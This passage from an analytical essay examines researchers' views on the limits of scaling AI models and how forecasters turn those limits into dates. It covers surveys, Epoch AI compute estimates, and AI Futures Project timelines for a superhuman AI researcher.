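Patel doesn't think AI has to learn as efficiently as people to be valuable. A person who had to read every public program on GitHub to become a competent developer would never finish, and even if they did, they could work on only one project at a time. A model can train on all that code once and use what it learned in billions of sessions.

The value of such training depends on how often people need the skill. If a company spends $10 million teaching a model a task that people do 100 million times a year, the training costs ten cents per use in the first year. If people do the task only 1,000 times a year, it costs $10,000 per use, and hiring a person who can learn the job in a week is probably cheaper. Patel expects AI companies to earn a great deal from common office tasks, but thinks many jobs regularly involve problems unlike anything in the training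 data. He includes software engineering among these jobs, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was in 2026.

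## How researchers and forecasters read the limits

Researchers who agree on how today's models fail still disagree about what would fix them, and forecasters have to turn that disagreement into dates.

### What today's models may be missing

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that researchers keep building human expertise into their programs, and that general methods keep beating those programs as computation gets cheaper. The language models that followed are the best evidence for his argument. As Econlib notes, they replaced systems built on linguistic rules with generic networks and huge amounts of data and computation.

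Sutton doesn't expect scaling language models to be enough, although many people take his bitter lesson as a reason to think it will be. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he objected that these models learn to imitate what people write and don't learn from the results of their own actions. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models one more method that relied too heavily on human knowledge. Developers have moved partway toward his position by using reinforcement learning, which lets a model learn from its own attempts. But they still start from a model trained on human text, and its parameters usually stay fixed after release.

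LeCun wants to change what models predict. According to Fortune (2025), he told the news agency AFP that "just scaling up LLMs" would not lead to human-level AI. In the design he prefers, an encoder turns video into vectors, and another network predicts the vectors of hidden or future parts from those of the visible parts. Training penalizes errors in the vectors rather than the pixels, so the system can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. To act, the system predicts the results of several possible movements and picks the movement whose result is closest to its goal.

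In June 2025 Meta, where LeCun then worked, released a model of this kind called V-JEPA 2. It learned from over a million hours of video but only 62 hours of robot recordings, and a robot arm using it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects 65% to 80% of the time. The result is encouraging for sample efficiency, though the task was very simple.

LeCun's specific predictions about language models have done badly. In early 2022 he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Language models answered such questions correctly within about a year. He also argued that errors accumulate. If each token has a chance e of taking an answer off course, an answer of n tokens is right with probability

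(1 − e)^n

Yann LeCun has argued that if each token has an independent chance e of making an answer wrong, and errors can't be corrected, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. With e = 0.1% and n = 10,000, that is about 1 in 22,000. Models now write correct proofs much longer than this because they can correct earlier mistakes. LeCun's doubts about robots have held up better.

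François Chollet, co-creator of the ARC-AGI benchmarks, defined intelligence in a 2019 paper as the efficiency with which a system gains new skills, given its prior knowledge and practice. By this definition, a program that needs millions of games to master chess is highly skilled but not very intelligent. Chollet expected larger language models alone to do badly on the ARC-AGI puzzles, and for years they did. GPT-3 scored 0% on the first benchmark in 2020, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% by reasoning at length before it answered, and Chollet called this a real breakthrough.

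The remedy was a new way to train and run the same kind of network, a smaller break with existing methods than many critics had expected. By Chollet's own standard, AI will have general intelligence when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Models did not meet that standard in 2026, when they failed on photographs of tangled ropes.

### Better averages and persistent surprises

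The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that debates about learning methods miss much of the difficulty. In *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, written around 2022, they replied to Sutton that his examples came from narrow tasks with clear right answers, whereas a team of data scientists working on car financing struggled even to decide what their model should predict. They added that a product often takes five or ten years to go from a successful prototype to the mass market, because real use keeps turning up cases its designers didn't foresee. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they predicted that AI would take decades to transform the economy because companies and institutions adapt slowly.

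Driverless cars have followed this pattern closely. The 2022 essay's claim that deep learning works well only in "a limited set of domains and tasks" has held up less well.

Data from inside AI companies also support the distinction between benchmarks and real work. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), compared the tasks that AI completes at OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from benchmarks. At 80% success, models could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The extrapolated estimates were roughly nine and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. Specialists finish familiar work up to ten times as fast as the general programmers whose times the benchmark uses, so some gap was expected, but these gaps are much larger. The OpenAI figure also already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

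The economist Joshua Gans offered an explanation for such uneven performance in a January 2026 paper, summarized by Econlib. In his model, an AI system has the answers at scattered points and estimates those in the gaps between them. Scaling adds points. If the points lie at random along a line, only 5% of the gaps (e^−3) are more than three times the average length, but 20% of random questions (4e^−3) fall into them because they are so long. Users therefore run into larger gaps than the average suggests, which statisticians call the inspection paradox. Doubling the number of points halves the average gap but leaves both percentages unchanged, so performance stays just as uneven relative to its average.

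Failures can still decline quickly. If the system fails only in gaps longer than some fixed length, and 20% of questions fall into such gaps, doubling the number of data points reduces that share to 1.7%, and doubling it again reduces the share to less than 0.01%. Real knowledge is less evenly spread, however. The web covers common subjects many times over and rare ones hardly at all, so new data mostly fill gaps that were already small. Failures then decline much more slowly, as they do with rare events on the road.

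### What researchers expect

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, ran the best-known survey on scaling. It asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce artificial general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

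*Future of AI Research* (AAAI, 2025) reports a survey of 475 people. About 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents could choose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 36% answered those in AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality* (2025). If the share who answered the scaling question was between these two, the 76% figure is based on answers from roughly 170 to 260 people.

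The question's wording is a bigger problem, because it covers all current approaches, not only language models, and leaves unclear how much a method can change before it stops being current. A respondent could count long reasoning trained by reinforcement learning as either scaling or a new idea. AAAI also published the results in March 2025, so they can't reflect anything models have done since.

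In October 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published interviews with experts on what stood between AI and the automation of most cognitive work. The report, *Understanding AI Trajectories* (Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, 2025), identifies eight limitations. According to AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (2025), most of the experts already believed that scaling language models would be enough to automate such work, so their views don't represent the whole field. Even so, they saw serious obstacles. Models did worse on work that is hard to check, on long tasks and in messy surroundings. They also made confident errors and didn't keep learning on the job, an ability some experts considered essential.

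Most of the experts also agreed that models failed to produce original scientific insights. Thirteen months later, Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and, according to Singal, gave it more credit than himself. Models therefore overcame this limit quickly in mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but the experts' concern about work that is hard to check still applies.

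Researchers interviewed more recently for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were similarly split. Some saw a fairly clear, continuous path to automating AI research, while others expected large obstacles. One thought automation would take a "quantum leap".

### Turning limits into dates

In August 2024 Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that would be possible in 2030 under each of four constraints, taken separately. Its central estimates were about 2 × 10²⁹ operations for the power supply, 9 × 10²⁹ for chips, 2 × 10³⁰ for data and 3 × 10³¹ for delay. Delay matters because each training step takes a minimum time, which limits how many steps fit into a run of a few months. Power was the tightest constraint, and it allowed about 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4.

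The lowest of the four estimates is a slightly optimistic forecast for all of them together. If power and chips each had an independent 50% chance of allowing a training run of a given size, both would allow it only 25% of the time. The method also shows only how far developers can scale. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes whether scaling keeps improving models from whether those improvements will ever add up to general intelligence.

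The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to predict abilities directly. For its *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025, it estimated when models would master a set of AI research tasks, then added time for each known gap between those tasks and real work, such as larger programs and slower feedback. The group has since built a model that extends past trends and allows for AI speeding up its own development. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about 3 to 5 years later than the group's previous model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the median date of the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

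The largest revision came on November 10, 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this as AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

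Their main evidence was a report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. It guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the increase, which gives a speedup from AI of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. Even the group's most aggressive forecast from August had put the chance of so large a speedup by November below 4%. Lifland and colleagues then estimated the date in several ways:

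| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in models' research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend workers' own estimates of how much AI helps them | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speedup from each point on an index of general ability | July or December 2027 |
| Use only runs of the group's full model that match the 1.7 speedup | February 2027 (median) |

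The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because several of these methods depend on METR's report or Anthropic's own data. METR's range for the overall pace is 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. At the low end, AI's contribution would be a factor of only about 1.24. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

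METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic also removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. Outsiders therefore can't check the evidence that bears most directly on structural barriers. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz considers a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat less likely than not. Naam's figures are also a reason for caution, though they measure the length of tasks AI can complete rather than the overall pace of research.

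### When the missing piece is an idea

All of these extrapolations assume that no barrier interrupts the trend. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls forecasts beyond a paradigm change "quite vacuous", because nobody knows what the new method will be or what resources it will need.

Suppose developers will overcome some limit once they use ten times today's computation, and computation grows fourfold a year. The wait would be log 10 / log 4, or about 1.7 years, which puts the date around August 2028. This forecast is fairly precise, since threefold or fivefold annual growth would change the wait only to 2.1 or 1.4 years.

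Now suppose the limit needs a new idea. The earlier limits that AI overcame lasted a median of 24 years, so suppose researchers have a constant chance of finding the idea each year, with even odds of success within 24 years. The chance of finding it within t years is then

1 − 2^(−t/24)

This gives about a 5% chance of success by August 2028 and a 25% chance within ten years, with a 10% chance that the search will take more than 80 years. After a year of failure, the median remaining wait is still 24 years.

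A forecaster who doesn't know which case applies has to combine them:

| Chance that ten times the computation is enough | Limit gone by end of 2028 | Limit gone by end of 2036 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62% | 70% | 2028 |
| 40% | 43% | 55% | 2033 |
| 20% | 25% | 40% | 2043 |

Two forecasters could agree on every measurement and still give median dates 15 years apart if one thinks the limit is probably an engineering hurdle and the other thinks it is probably structural. A single date doesn't show this disagreement, which is a good reason to plan for several possibilities, as the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* does.

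The 24-year figure comes from a time when people did all the research. If AI made the search for ideas ten times as fast, the median wait would be 2.4 years, and the median date would be 2028 in all three rows. The forecast for a structural barrier therefore depends heavily on whether AI can both improve existing methods and find new ones. Lifland and colleagues' estimates rest largely on models' research judgment, but a record of steady improvements to one method is weak evidence about how quickly AI would find a different one.
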